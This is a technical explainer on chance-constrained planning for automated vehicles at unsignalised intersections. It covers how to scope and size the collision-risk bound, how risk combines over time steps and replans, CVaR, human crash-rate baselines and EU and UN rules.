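# Chance-Constrained Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections Without Signals: Setting the Collision-Risk Bound and Measuring Its Cost in Throughput

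## Crossing without traffic lights, and what a chance constraint adds

Chance-constrained planning is a method for choosing an automated vehicle's movements when the positions and next moves of other vehicles are uncertain. The planner, the program that makes this choice, searches for the quickest manoeuvre whose computed probability of a collision does not exceed a preset limit. This limit is called the risk bound, written Δ, and the requirement to stay within it is a chance constraint. The method suits intersections without traffic lights, where each crossing depends on a judgement about whether the way will stay clear. That judgement needs to be cautious enough to avoid a crash but not so cautious that a queue forms.

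Unsignalised intersections, which include those with stop or yield signs and those with no signs, are the most common kind in the United States, according to the Federal Highway Administration's page *About Intersection Safety*. Roughly a quarter of US traffic deaths and half of the injuries happen at intersections. Of the 12,036 intersection deaths in 2022, 4,204 occurred at intersections with traffic lights and nearly two-thirds at places without them. The count includes deaths at driveways, and these totals do not show which kind of intersection is more dangerous per crossing.

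### The intersection and a running example

Where two two-way roads meet at a right angle and traffic keeps to the right, vehicles arrive from four directions and can turn left, go straight or turn right, which makes twelve movements. A conflict point is a place where two of these paths cross or merge, so vehicles could collide there. *C62 Guidance*, from the North Carolina Department of Transportation (NCDOT), links conflict points to delay as well as crashes, because one of the two vehicles often has to slow down or stop. Published counts vary with the definition used. FHWA gives 32 for a four-way intersection: 16 where paths cross, 8 where they merge and 8 where they separate. The survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) gives 16, which matches the crossings alone. The definition used here, which includes crossings and merges, gives 24.

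An example with one conflict point illustrates most of what a planner has to handle. Car A, which is automated, needs to turn left across the lane of an oncoming car, B.

In *Baseline Analysis of Driver Performance at Intersections for the Left-Turn Assist*, Stevens, Lam and colleagues (2020) measured the gaps that drivers accept when turning left across oncoming traffic. They defined the gap as the time from when the driver started, or could first have started, until the oncoming vehicle reached the point where the paths crossed. Drivers accepted gaps of 5.0 seconds on average, with individual drivers' averages ranging from 3.6 to 6.6 seconds. In 45 crashes during the same manoeuvre, the average gap was 1.8 seconds. The turn itself takes about 3 seconds. In an earlier study of a Berkeley intersection, which Stevens and colleagues review, cars took 2.8 seconds from the start of the turn to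 clear the oncoming lane if they did not stop first, and 3.1 seconds if they started from a queue. Some of these recordings come from intersections with lights, so the figures are only a rough guide to intersections without them. Using these figures, A needs about 3 seconds to turn and B is 5 seconds away, which leaves A about 2 seconds to spare.

### Who decides

In one setting, an intersection manager, a roadside computer with a radio link, directs the traffic. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which a control zone surrounds the intersection, with the conflict area at its centre. Connected automated vehicles are self-driving vehicles that exchange their state and plans with each other or with the manager. Inside the zone, each one transmits its estimated position, speed, heading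 and intended direction. The manager plans for all of them together and sends them instructions.

The idea grew out of reservation systems, which Krishnan, Aadithya and colleagues (2018), in *A Look at Motion Planning for AVs at an Intersection*, liken to air traffic management. A vehicle requests a slot and waits for permission, which early versions granted first come, first served. Khonji, Alyassi and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection*, keep the request but replace the queue with an optimisation that decides which vehicles should go, and how fast, within a risk bound. A manager that directs both A and B can slow B slightly so that A gets through.

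In the other setting, there is no manager, and a single automated vehicle makes its own decisions among human drivers and controls only its own speed. *Stochastic MPC with Multi-modal Predictions for Traffic Intersections* (Nair, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2021) studies almost exactly the case of A and B. The automated car reaches the intersection first and plans to turn left, with no radio contact with the oncoming car. Its forecasting software gives three possibilities, from most to least likely: the other driver gives way, turns left too, or drives straight on.

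### What the planner does not know

Position is the most basic unknown. Satellite positioning and motion sensors are noisy, so a vehicle's estimate of its own location is slightly wrong, and its estimate of another vehicle's is usually worse. Vehicles also don't follow their planned paths exactly. Khonji and colleagues point out that cars from different makers may run different control software, so two cars given the same reference path will drive slightly different paths, and that road and weather conditions add to the error.

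Other drivers' intentions matter mostly when there is no manager, since a managed vehicle transmits where it is going. One field study in the review by Stevens and colleagues found it very difficult to tell from a driver's approach speed whether the driver meant to turn left at once or stop for the oncoming car. A manager has to deal with lost messages, because vehicles share limited radio bandwidth and their transmissions interfere with one another or drop out. When this happens in the system of Bai and colleagues, the manager uses a prediction of the vehicle's position, which adds to the uncertainty about where the vehicle is.

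Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, tested the effect of leaving some of this out. They simulated 100 encounters between two vehicles at a four-way unsignalised intersection. Their full system had no collisions, but each of three changes led to some. The system collided in 29% of trials when a random guess replaced its estimate of the other driver's intention, in 9% when it assumed the other car would continue straight at constant speed, and in 5% when it treated position measurements as nearly perfect. The 29% figure slightly overstates the importance of estimating intention, because the random guess was wrong two times in three and the system treated it as certain, which is worse than treating the intention as unknown.

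A planner can express this uncertainty in numbers with a probability distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, such as the places car B might be two seconds from now. Many planners assume a bell-shaped normal (Gaussian) distribution, or a mixture of several, one for each manoeuvre B might make. Covariance describes how far B's position tends to vary in each direction and whether errors in different directions tend to occur together. It can be drawn on a map as an ellipse around the expected position, and the ellipse generally grows as the forecast reaches further ahead.

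### The problem in one formula

In words, the planner should get traffic through as fast as it can while keeping the probability of a collision at or below Δ. Khonji and colleagues write this, in slightly simplified notation, as

**maximise E[U(s₀, a₀) + U(s₁, a₁) + … + U(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁)] subject to Pr(collision) ≤ Δ**

Here s is the situation at each time step, a is the action, and U is the progress the action brings. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes. The planning horizon, h, is the number of time steps the plan covers.

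Nair and colleagues write the bound as ε, and Bai and colleagues write it as ξ. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) uses 1 − σ, applies the bound separately at every time step, and minimises expected cost, which is equivalent to maximising progress. The meaning of a given Δ depends heavily on whether Pr(collision) refers to one moment or to a whole crossing.

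The maximisation is over policies, which are rules that give an action for every situation that might arise, rather than over fixed sequences of actions. Nair and colleagues explain that a fixed sequence of accelerations has to keep car A clear of B whether B yields, turns or drives on, and waiting may be the only way to do that. Under a policy, A can creep forward, then complete the turn if B slows or stop if it does not.

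Planners also replan as the vehicle moves, because forecasts quickly lose accuracy. In receding-horizon planning, which engineers usually call model predictive control (MPC), the vehicle carries out only the first step of its plan, then takes new measurements and plans again. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* that, on real intersection data, a forecast of a vehicle's position 4 seconds ahead varied by up to 28 metres. Often, no plan could avoid that whole range of positions from the start.

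Two recurring measures of progress are throughput, the number of vehicles that clear the intersection per unit of time, and total passing time, which is how long a fixed group takes to clear it. A lower total passing time is better. If four cars get through in 12 seconds, the total passing time is 12 seconds and the throughput is 20 vehicles a minute.

For A and B the constraint reduces to simple arithmetic. Suppose A needs exactly 3 seconds, and B's arrival time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds (an invented figure). Count it as a collision if B arrives before A has cleared the lane. With B due in 5 seconds, A's spare 2 seconds are 2.5 standard deviations, and the probability of a collision is about 0.6%. A bound of 1% permits the turn and a bound of 0.1% forbids it. Put the other way round, the bound sets the shortest gap that A may accept:

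| Risk bound Δ | Shortest acceptable gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 s |
| 1% | 4.9 s |
| 0.1% | 5.5 s |

Better sensing shortens all of these gaps. Halving the standard deviation to 0.4 seconds reduces the gap for the strictest bound to 4.2 seconds, which saves A nearly as much time as loosening the bound a hundredfold would.

### Charging for collisions instead

A planner can also replace the bound with a penalty c for collisions and maximise expected progress minus c × Pr(collision). This is easier to compute. It also discourages small risks that bring no benefit, whereas a chance constraint alone permits any risk within the bound, so under a 1% bound A will take a 0.9% risk to save half a second.

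But under a fixed penalty, the collision risk that A accepts rises with the traffic. Suppose turning now saves A 5 seconds of waiting, and c is 1,000 seconds. A then turns whenever the probability of a collision is below 0.5%. If a line of cars behind B raises the wait to 30 seconds, A turns whenever that probability is below 3%.

Experiments show that penalties are hard to tune. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), a path planner with a penalty of 1 went straight through an obstacle, making failure certain, because a detour would have increased its objective by more than the penalty. Penalties of 10 and 100 produced safer paths, but no value guaranteed a bound on risk, and heavy penalties often led to needlessly long detours.

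Sometimes no penalty works at all. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents an algorithm for chance-constrained decision problems, includes a case of this kind, and the same thing can happen to car A. Say that waiting saves no time and carries no risk, a cautious turn saves 4 seconds at a 0.9% risk, and a bold turn saves 10 seconds at 2%. Under a 1% bound the cautious turn is the right choice. A penalty below 500 seconds makes the bold turn score best, and one above 500 makes waiting score best. The cautious turn never wins. (A planner allowed to toss a coin could alternate between waiting and the bold turn, saving 5 seconds on average at an average risk of 1%, though few people would want to meet it on the road.)

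One reason to use a chance constraint instead of a penalty is that someone can compare a stated probability with the share of crossings that end in a collision, but can't check a penalty of 1,000 seconds this way. This is a better reason than the one Khonji and colleagues give for discouraging penalties. They say chance constraints represent risk more naturally, which is more of a preference than an argument.

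### Guarding against everything

A worst-case constraint is stricter than a chance constraint. In *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), the worst-case constraint must hold for every state of a human-driven car that has nonzero probability, while the chance constraint need not hold for some of those states. If its assumptions are right, the worst-case constraint rules out collisions. The designer also needs to know only the limits of what other vehicles can do, such as their maximum acceleration, and these are easier to establish than probabilities.

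Worst-case planning then depends on the limits placed on B's arrival time. A normal distribution has no limits, so B might in principle arrive at any moment, and no gap would ever be long enough for A. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023), worst-case methods can guarantee safety when the uncertainty is bounded, but they are too cautious and may find no solution in crowded scenes. If B can be at most 3 seconds early, A needs a 6-second gap and will refuse the 5-second gap that the average driver takes. Xu and colleagues add that the method combines all of B's possible manoeuvres into one forbidden region, however unlikely some of them are, so the vehicle may freeze. Excessive caution looks much the same whatever its cause. In the left-turn simulations of *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path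 Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), one comparison planner deadlocked with the oncoming traffic and another waited unnecessarily.

Worst-case planning looks more promising with an intersection manager, because vehicles declare their routes and the remaining errors are smaller. Bai and colleagues cite one earlier scheme that works this way. A common shortcut there is to put a fixed buffer around each vehicle, but Khonji and colleagues object that designers tune the buffer's size by trial and error and that the size has no clear relation to the probability of a collision. With a chance constraint, the planner computes the buffer from the uncertainty, so the buffer shrinks when the measurements are good.

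The safety margin can also grow until the road is too narrow for it. Xu and colleagues ran a chance-constrained planner for comparison, with a 1% limit at each time step. The planner found no solution in 14.2% of its planning cycles and repeated its last workable command in those cases. It collided in 10 of 100 trials. Much of that failure is due to the fallback, which a designer could improve, but the result shows that including Δ as a constraint does not by itself keep the collision rate below Δ.

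The formula also omits severity, so a scrape at walking pace and a side impact at full speed each count as one collision. Ren and colleagues discuss an alternative, conditional value-at-risk, which accounts for how badly a plan violates the safety constraint. In their small numerical comparison, it could make plans excessively cautious and much slower to compute, and they kept the chance constraint.

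## Deciding what the bound covers

A collision risk of 1% could refer to car A's next half-second, to its whole left turn, or to everything that happens at the intersection during that turn. Δ therefore has no practical meaning until the designer fixes its scope, which is the stretch of driving and the set of vehicles it covers.

Suppose four connected vehicles cross together in 20 time steps. They form six pairs, and the intersection manager replans every five steps, making four plans in total. The table shows the maximum probability of a collision during the whole crossing when every individual 1% bound holds.

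| What the 1% bound covers | Total over the crossing |
|---|---|
| One pair at one time step | 6 × 20 × 1% = 120%, so no limit at all |
| One pair for one action each, such as a full turn | 6 × 1% = 6% |
| All vehicles over one five-step plan | 4 × 1% = 4% |
| All vehicles over the whole crossing | 1% |

Many planners use the narrowest scope, which is the easiest to compute. In the system of Bai and colleagues, the bound ξ limits the probability that one vehicle is too close to one other vehicle at one predicted time step, and the designer may set ξ anywhere between 0 and 0.5. *Robust Real-Time Coordination of CAVs* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scope for connected vehicles that negotiate their plans directly with one another. Scope also helps explain why the comparison planner of Xu and colleagues collided in 10 of 100 trials despite its 1% limit at each time step, since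 a 1% risk at each of ten steps can add up to a total risk of about 10%.

Other planners use a wider scope. Khonji and colleagues compute a risk for each pair of manoeuvres but apply a single Δ to all vehicles and all conflict points over the planning horizon, so ten cars share the same risk allowance as two would. Ren and colleagues set one bound for a whole turn by one automated car, covering every other vehicle it meets. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) sets one bound for a single vehicle's entire plan, covering all obstacles.

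Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, argue for bounding risk over the whole mission, which at an intersection means the whole crossing, because a vehicle's owner cares about the risk of the trip and a limit at each instant controls that risk only indirectly. They concede that a mission-wide bound is harder to handle, because the planner has to work with probabilities of entire trajectories.

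### Adding up the steps

Most planners that bound a whole plan still compute risk one step at a time, so they need a way to combine the steps. The safest one is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. Let Cₖ be the event that A and B are in collision at step k. Adding up the probabilities of C₁, C₂ and so on counts every outcome with a collision at least once, and it counts an outcome in which the cars overlap for three steps three times. The sum can therefore be too high but never too low:

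**Pr(C₁ or C₂ or … or C_N) ≤ Pr(C₁) + Pr(C₂) + … + Pr(C_N)**

With a bound of 0.1 per pair and step, and 20 steps, the right-hand side is 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the crossing.

The second way starts from the probability of staying clear. This is exactly the probability of being clear at step 1, times the probability of being clear at step 2 given that the cars were clear at step 1, and so on. If the steps are independent, the "given that" conditions make no difference. Writing pₖ for the collision probability at step k, the result is the product formula:

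**Pr(collision) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) = 1 − ∏(1 − pₖ)**

If the collision probability is 0.1 at each of 20 steps and the steps are independent, the probability of a collision during the crossing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If instead the same misjudgement of B's speed would cause a collision at all 20 steps, the probability is 10%. So when every step is at its limit, the probability for the crossing can be anything from 10% to 100%, depending on how the steps are related.

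To guarantee a collision risk of at most 10% for the whole crossing through the union bound, the planner has to limit the risk at each step to 0.5% if the crossing takes 20 steps, and to 0.05% if it takes 200. Wang and Gros point out that for long missions the limit per step comes so close to zero that it acts like a hard constraint.

Both formulas also depend on how finely the planner divides time. The sum in the union bound equals the expected number of steps spent in collision, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the number of steps that a collision lasts on average. (In a forecast, the two cars pass through each other.) Take A's left turn, with its true collision probability of 0.6%, and suppose that an overlap lasts one second:

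| Time steps per second | Union bound | Product formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 60% | 45% |

The traffic is the same in every row. De Groot and colleagues note that as the steps get finer, the sum grows without limit and the product result approaches 1, whatever the real probability is. The planner then overestimates risk everywhere and may find no plan at all. Khonji and colleagues use the product formula over many closely spaced moments to get the risk between two manoeuvres, so their figure will usually be too high, which is safe but wastes capacity. The formula can also give too low a figure. If two possible collisions each have a probability of 10% and can never both happen, the true total is 20%, but the formula gives 19%.

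Researchers disagree about how much the union bound overestimates risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* compares three cases. If the possible failures exclude one another, the union bound is exact. If they are independent, a plan that uses all of a 1% bound, split equally among 20 possible failures, has a true failure probability of about 0.995%. If all N failures always happen together, the true probability is only Δ/N, where Δ is the bound. Ono, Williams and Blackmore expect practical problems to lie near the first case, because hitting an obstacle at one step does not usually mean hitting it at others. That is reasonable for long time steps but hard to believe at ten steps a second, since two cars that collide would overlap in the forecast for several steps.

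Intersection simulations by Ren and colleagues suggest that much of the allowed risk goes unused even at two steps a second. They divided a 5% bound over eight steps and all other vehicles, then tested the resulting trajectories against 10,000 samples of the other vehicles' parameters. Whenever the planner found a way through, the collision rate was 0%. The samples came from the planner's own forecast, so this result measures the slack in the mathematics and is only weak evidence of safety on a road. Other approximations in their method also contributed to the slack.

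De Groot and colleagues' planner samples possible futures, each containing a full trajectory for every obstacle, and looks for a plan that avoids those trajectories. Because it doesn't add up the risk at each step, a collision that lasts ten steps counts once. In simulations among pedestrians, it met the risk bound and reached its goal faster than planners that bounded the risk at each step.

### Spending risk where it saves time

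A planner that relies on the union bound can choose how to divide Δ among steps, which is called risk allocation. It gives each step i a share δᵢ, keeps the collision probability at that step at or below δᵢ, and keeps the sum of the shares at or below Δ. It can also divide Δ among vehicle pairs or conflict points instead of steps.

Ono and colleagues explain the idea with a racing car. The driver wants to reach the goal as quickly as possible, with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall over the whole race. A good driver goes close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and stays well away on the straight, where going closer saves no time. This gets the car to the goal sooner than keeping the same safety margin everywhere, at the same total risk.

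At an intersection, the moment when A crosses B's path corresponds to the corner. Suppose A's plan has 20 steps and a 1% bound, and B can be near A during only two of them. An equal split allots 0.05% to each step, so the shares for the other 18 steps go unused. If the planner instead allots 0.5% to each of the two dangerous steps, the required margin at those steps shrinks from 3.3 to 2.6 standard deviations of the position error, assuming a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of one metre, A can pass 70 centimetres closer to B.

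Dividing the risk bound unevenly among time steps helps less when every step is dangerous, because the tails of a normal distribution fall off so fast that doubling a step's share shortens its margin only slightly. Most of the benefit comes from reducing the shares of steps that don't need them.

Optimising the shares makes the problem harder to solve. Wang and Gros describe a slow earlier method that alternates between adjusting the shares and replanning the path, and they note that the result is still too cautious because of the union bound. Ono and colleagues can optimise the shares and the path together efficiently when there are no obstacles. An intersection always has obstacles, so their planner would also have to search over which side of each one to pass. Ren and colleagues keep the equal split, although some on-board planners optimise their risk levels.

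### The risk from here to the end of the plan

If a plan can branch, for example when A creeps forward and then goes or stops depending on B, a list of steps doesn't describe the risk, because different branches carry different amounts of it. The useful quantity is execution risk, the probability of a collision at any time between the present state and the end of the plan.

Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, compute it recursively for one automated vehicle. With r(s) for the probability of a collision in state s, and T(s, a, s′) for the probability that the planned action a leads from s to s′, the execution risk is

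**ER(s) = r(s) + (1 − r(s)) × Σ T(s, a, s′) ER(s′)**

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Either the collision happens now, or the car survives this state and faces the average of the risks that follow. The calculation starts at the last step, where only r(s) remains, and works backwards. The chance constraint is then simply that the execution risk of the starting state is at most Δ.

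Suppose creeping forward carries a 0.1% risk. B then slows with a probability of 80%, and A completes the turn at a risk of 0.2%. Otherwise B drives on, and A stops at a risk of 0.5%. The weighted average of the two later risks is 0.26%, so the execution risk is 0.1% + 0.999 × 0.26%, or about 0.36%. The plan meets a 0.4% bound even though the branch in which B drives on exceeds it. The constraint does not separately limit the risk a passenger faces once that branch occurs.

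The recursion counts a collision that lasts several steps only once, because each term assumes that the car has not yet collided. But it is exact only if the state contains everything that links the risk at one step to the risk at the next. If A's position estimate is a metre off throughout the turn and the state does not include that error, the risks calculated for later steps will be wrong.

Khonji and colleagues extend this to many vehicles by adding the execution risks at each conflict point, which gives them a linear constraint for an integer program. They treat the sum as exact, arguing that any two vehicles can collide at only one point. But more than one pair of vehicles could collide during the same crossing, so the sum is better treated as an upper bound, though the difference is negligible when the risks are small.

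### A fresh allowance with every new plan

In receding-horizon planning, the vehicle replans after each step with the full Δ, as if it had taken no risk so far, and none of these formulas solves this problem.

*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang et al., 2021) illustrates this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves. The chance of a crash is 10% if the car takes the first curve at 100 mph, and 10% if it takes the second at 90 mph. Either curve is safe at 70 mph. The bound for the whole track is 10%, so the first plan is to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70 mph. If the car survives the first curve, the planner replans with a new 10% bound and takes the second at 90 mph. The probability of a crash over the whole drive is then 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%, which exceeds the bound even though each plan met it.

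How much extra risk this allows depends on the length of the horizon. Take a 20-step crossing in which the car replans after every step and each plan has a 1% bound, spread evenly over its steps:

| Planning horizon | Risk in the step carried out | Total over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.05% | 1% |
| 10 steps | 0.1% | 2% |
| 5 steps | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1 step | 1% | 20% |

So with the same Δ, a short horizon permits more risk over time than a long one. But if all of each plan's risk falls in its first step, as on the first curve of the racetrack, the total is 20% regardless of the horizon's length.

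Huang and colleagues prove that scaling the bound to the horizon, so that a plan covering a quarter of the crossing gets a quarter of Δ, does not work either. The planner can still allocate the whole quarter to the step it is about to take, and do so again each time it replans. In the worst case, the total risk exceeds the intended bound by a factor equal to the number of steps in the horizon.

Khonji and colleagues solve their problem on a rolling basis and don't describe subtracting risk already taken, so their Δ limits the risk of each plan, not of the whole crossing. The same is true of de Groot and colleagues' planner. A bound on each time step is less affected by being renewed with each new plan, because the planner can't move risk from later steps into the present one, but the total risk still grows with the number of steps.

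### Carrying the budget forward

Several methods spread one risk allowance over the whole turn. The simplest gives each future moment a fixed share. Ren and colleagues do this by always planning to the end of the turn, with a horizon that shrinks as the car advances. The fifth step of the turn has the same share in the first plan as in the fourth, so replanning does not increase the total risk allowed. They prove that the trajectory as driven meets the original bound, provided that the forecasts are right and the planner always finds a solution. Their basic planner failed to find one in 7 of 100 trials at a T-intersection, and the guarantee does not cover those trials. Fixed shares also prevent the planner from saving unused risk for a moment when it would be more useful.

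In Wang and Gros's method, the controller calculates how likely the old plan is to succeed from the present state before adopting a new one. The new plan must be at least γ times as likely to succeed, where γ is 1 or slightly less. On the racetrack, the old plan after the first curve was to drive at 70 with no risk, so with γ = 1 the new plan can't carry any risk either, and the total risk stays at 10%. With γ below 1, each new plan can reduce the chance of success by a factor of γ, and these factors multiply. If the first plan has a 99.5% chance of success and the mission requires 99%, each of 19 later plans can be about 0.03% less likely to succeed than the plan it replaces.

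A solution always exists under this rule, since the controller can keep the old plan. But if B unexpectedly stops and the old plan becomes almost perfectly safe, the new plan has to be almost perfectly safe too, so A can't use the extra safety margin to go faster. If B unexpectedly speeds up, the rule lets A continue at a risk well above the original bound. The guarantee applies to the average over many crossings. Wang and Gros plan to the end of the mission each time and leave shorter horizons to later work.

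Huang and colleagues give the planner a starting risk budget ρ₀, and each plan must fit within what is left. After every action, the planner deducts the probability of a collision at the next step and the probability of a collision during an emergency stop from there. If no plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle makes that emergency stop. The designer can also add a small amount δ to the budget at every step, which suits a vehicle that drives all day. The probability of a collision over T steps is then at most ρ₀ + δT.

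At a simulated T-junction in a yard for lorry trailers, with another vehicle turning left and a 1% risk budget, the planner that kept an account of the risk it had taken collided in 1.0% of 1,000 trials. A planner that renewed its budget collided in only 0.1%, because the encounter contained a single risky event and the planner's forecasts ignored what it would observe later, which made it cautious. The danger of renewal is proven in theory but did not appear in this test. A third planner, which kept no account and made more optimistic assumptions about future observations, collided in 1.5%. In a second test, a left turn among two other vehicles with a budget of one in a million, keeping an account reduced the cost of the trip by 9.6% compared with renewal. No planner collided, but 1,000 trials are too few to confirm a bound that small.

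This is the most practical of the three methods for an intersection because it works with a planning horizon shorter than the crossing and lets the planner save risk for later. However, Huang and colleagues do not count a collision if their own vehicle is stationary. An intersection designer should not accept that definition, because it treats a car that brakes to a stop in the middle of B's lane as safe.

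The same idea is used in other fields. *PRO-SPECT* (2026), a planner for teams of drones and ground vehicles, replans only part of a mission at a time. It uses the success probabilities of the remaining tours to calculate how much risk that part may take, so that the bound on the whole mission holds whenever it replans.

### Weighing how bad a collision is

Unlike the bounds so far, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) accounts for severity. The designer chooses a loss, such as how many seconds too early B arrives, with negative values when there is time to spare. CVaR at the 1% level is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes, and the constraint requires this average to be zero or less.

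Two plans for A might each carry a 0.8% chance that B arrives too early, and otherwise leave A a second to spare. B would be 0.1 seconds too early under the first plan and 2 seconds too early under the second. A 1% chance constraint permits both. CVaR averages how early B is over the worst 1% of outcomes, which here are the 0.8% in which B is too early and another 0.2% in which A has its second to spare. The average is −0.12 seconds for the first plan, which passes, and +1.4 seconds for the second, which fails. A rare but extreme manoeuvre by another driver can produce this kind of difference.

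If the uncertainty follows a single normal distribution, replacing the chance constraint with CVaR has the same effect as reducing Δ. For A's turn, with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, the 1% chance constraint requires a gap of 4.9 seconds and the 1% CVaR constraint requires 5.1 seconds. A chance constraint of about 0.4% also requires 5.1 seconds.

This also weakens one argument against CVaR. Ren and colleagues used the same level for both kinds of constraint when they found CVaR too cautious. At the same level, any plan that satisfies the CVaR constraint also satisfies the chance constraint, so some of the extra caution follows from the definition. A designer could remove it by choosing a looser level for CVaR.

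The extra computation is a more serious objection, although designers can reduce it. *Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) covers a family of measures that includes CVaR. Its planner calculates the allowance for the vehicle's own motion errors before the drive, so during the drive it handles only the constraints that depend on the distance to obstacles.

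CVaR is also harder to check than a collision probability, which can be estimated by counting collisions. Estimating the average of the worst 1% of outcomes requires measuring the severity of each, and the result depends on a few extreme cases. A loss measured in seconds or metres of overlap is also a poor guide to injury, and impact speed would be a better one.

A designer can also treat severe crashes differently by using several chance constraints. Khonji and colleagues allow a separate Δ for each type of failure. In an example from Ono and colleagues, an aircraft may miss its route goals with a probability of 1% but enter a storm or a no-fly zone with a probability of only 0.0001%. At an intersection, one bound could cover all contact and a much smaller one could cover impacts above 30 km/h. For harm that builds up, such as time spent dangerously close to other cars, Alyassi and Khonji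 bound the probability that the total over a run exceeds a limit. They distinguish this from a bound on the average, which does not limit the probability of a bad run. For example, the average damage is the same whether one crossing in a hundred causes one unit of damage or one in ten thousand causes a hundred units.

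## Choosing how large the bound should be

Once the scope of Δ is fixed, a designer can work out how large Δ should be from a crash rate that people would accept. The designer finds out how often vehicles crash at intersections now, checks what regulators require, adjusts for severity and exposure, and converts the result to the scope that the planner uses. The resulting bound is usually far smaller than those in published research.

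### How often vehicles crash at intersections now

Road authorities count crashes per million vehicles entering an intersection. The Federal Highway Administration calculates the rate as

**crash rate = 1,000,000 × C / (365 × N × V)**

where C is the number of crashes in N years and V is the number of vehicles entering per day. In its two examples, one intersection has 25 crashes in five years and the other has 22, but the second has less than half the traffic, so its rate is almost twice as high.

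Crash rates at real intersections vary about tenfold. A crash table from the Minnesota House of Representatives gives the state average for rural intersections where only the minor road has to stop. The highest figure below is for a busy intersection in Albuquerque, calculated with *Crash Rate*, an online tool from Minnesota's transport department.

| Intersection | Crashes per million entering vehicles | One crash per |
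|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, rural, stop on minor road (average, 2008–2012) | 0.26 | 3.9 million vehicles |
| Federal example, 14,000 vehicles a day | 0.98 | 1.0 million |
| Federal example, 6,500 vehicles a day | 1.85 | 540,000 |
| Albuquerque, Lomas at Louisiana | 2.56 | 390,000 |

The calculations below use one crash per million entering vehicles as the crash rate for human drivers. A designer working on a particular site should instead use the rate for similar intersections nearby.

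Rates for severe crashes are much less reliable at a single site. MnDOT's *Intersection Safety Screening* (2022) gives a rate of 3.65 fatal and serious-injury crashes per 100 million entering vehicles for one urban intersection with lights. That rate equals one crash in five years at 15,013 vehicles a day.

A rate for a single manoeuvre is harder to find, because few places count turns. In *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020) estimated the rate for left turns across oncoming traffic when queued cars block the view. They took the San Francisco intersection with the most crashes of this type, 10 between 2011 and 2017, and assumed 100 left turns an hour during four peak hours each weekday. This gave 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per turn, or one crash per 71,000 turns. They treated this as an upper limit on acceptable risk, since it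 comes from the worst site in the city. The estimate is probably too high even for that site, because they divided crashes from all hours by peak-hour turns alone.

Driverless taxis now provide a second reference. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver, and sorts crashes into eleven types. Human Progress reports that injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark. Waymo had driven 271.3 million such miles by June 2026, and EVwire reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes of all types over the first 220 million.

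These rates are per mile, but the percentage reduction also applies per crossing if the taxis and the human drivers passed through similar numbers of intersections per mile. The evidence comes from one company, and other fleets are harder to judge. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US insurers' research institute IIHS, explains that companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

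### What regulators require

Under Regulation 2022/1426, the European Union's rule for approving driverless vehicles, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and has to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. A footnote in the EUR-Lex text suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but this figure isn't binding.

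Guidance from the EU's Joint Research Centre calls this figure an example and allows other measures, including injuries, collisions and impact energy. It also notes that the figure comes from general accident data and leaves out the performance of careful, competent drivers, which manufacturers are supposed to consider where data exist. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rule in March 2026, mainly to cover automated parking, and left the criterion unchanged.

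The EU regulation is more specific about gaps: when a driverless car turns across oncoming traffic, the oncoming driver should not have to slow down. In dense traffic the driver may have to, but must always have time to react within 1.5 seconds and stop while braking at no more than 3 m/s². Manufacturers may use other values if they document and justify them. At 50 km/h, reacting and stopping takes 53 metres, which a car at constant speed covers in 3.8 seconds. If B must still be 3.8 seconds away when car A clears B's lane, A's 3-second turn needs a gap of 6.8 seconds. The most cautious driver in Stevens and colleagues' study accepted 6.6 seconds on average. With the running example's standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, a 6.8-second gap corresponds to a collision probability of about one in a million.

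The United Nations rules contain no comparable number. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June 2026 and that they require automated driving at least as good as a competent human driver's. One of the two parallel texts is a global technical regulation, which each country can choose whether to adopt into its own law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, reports that this regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements and that the United States will almost certainly not copy it into federal rules.

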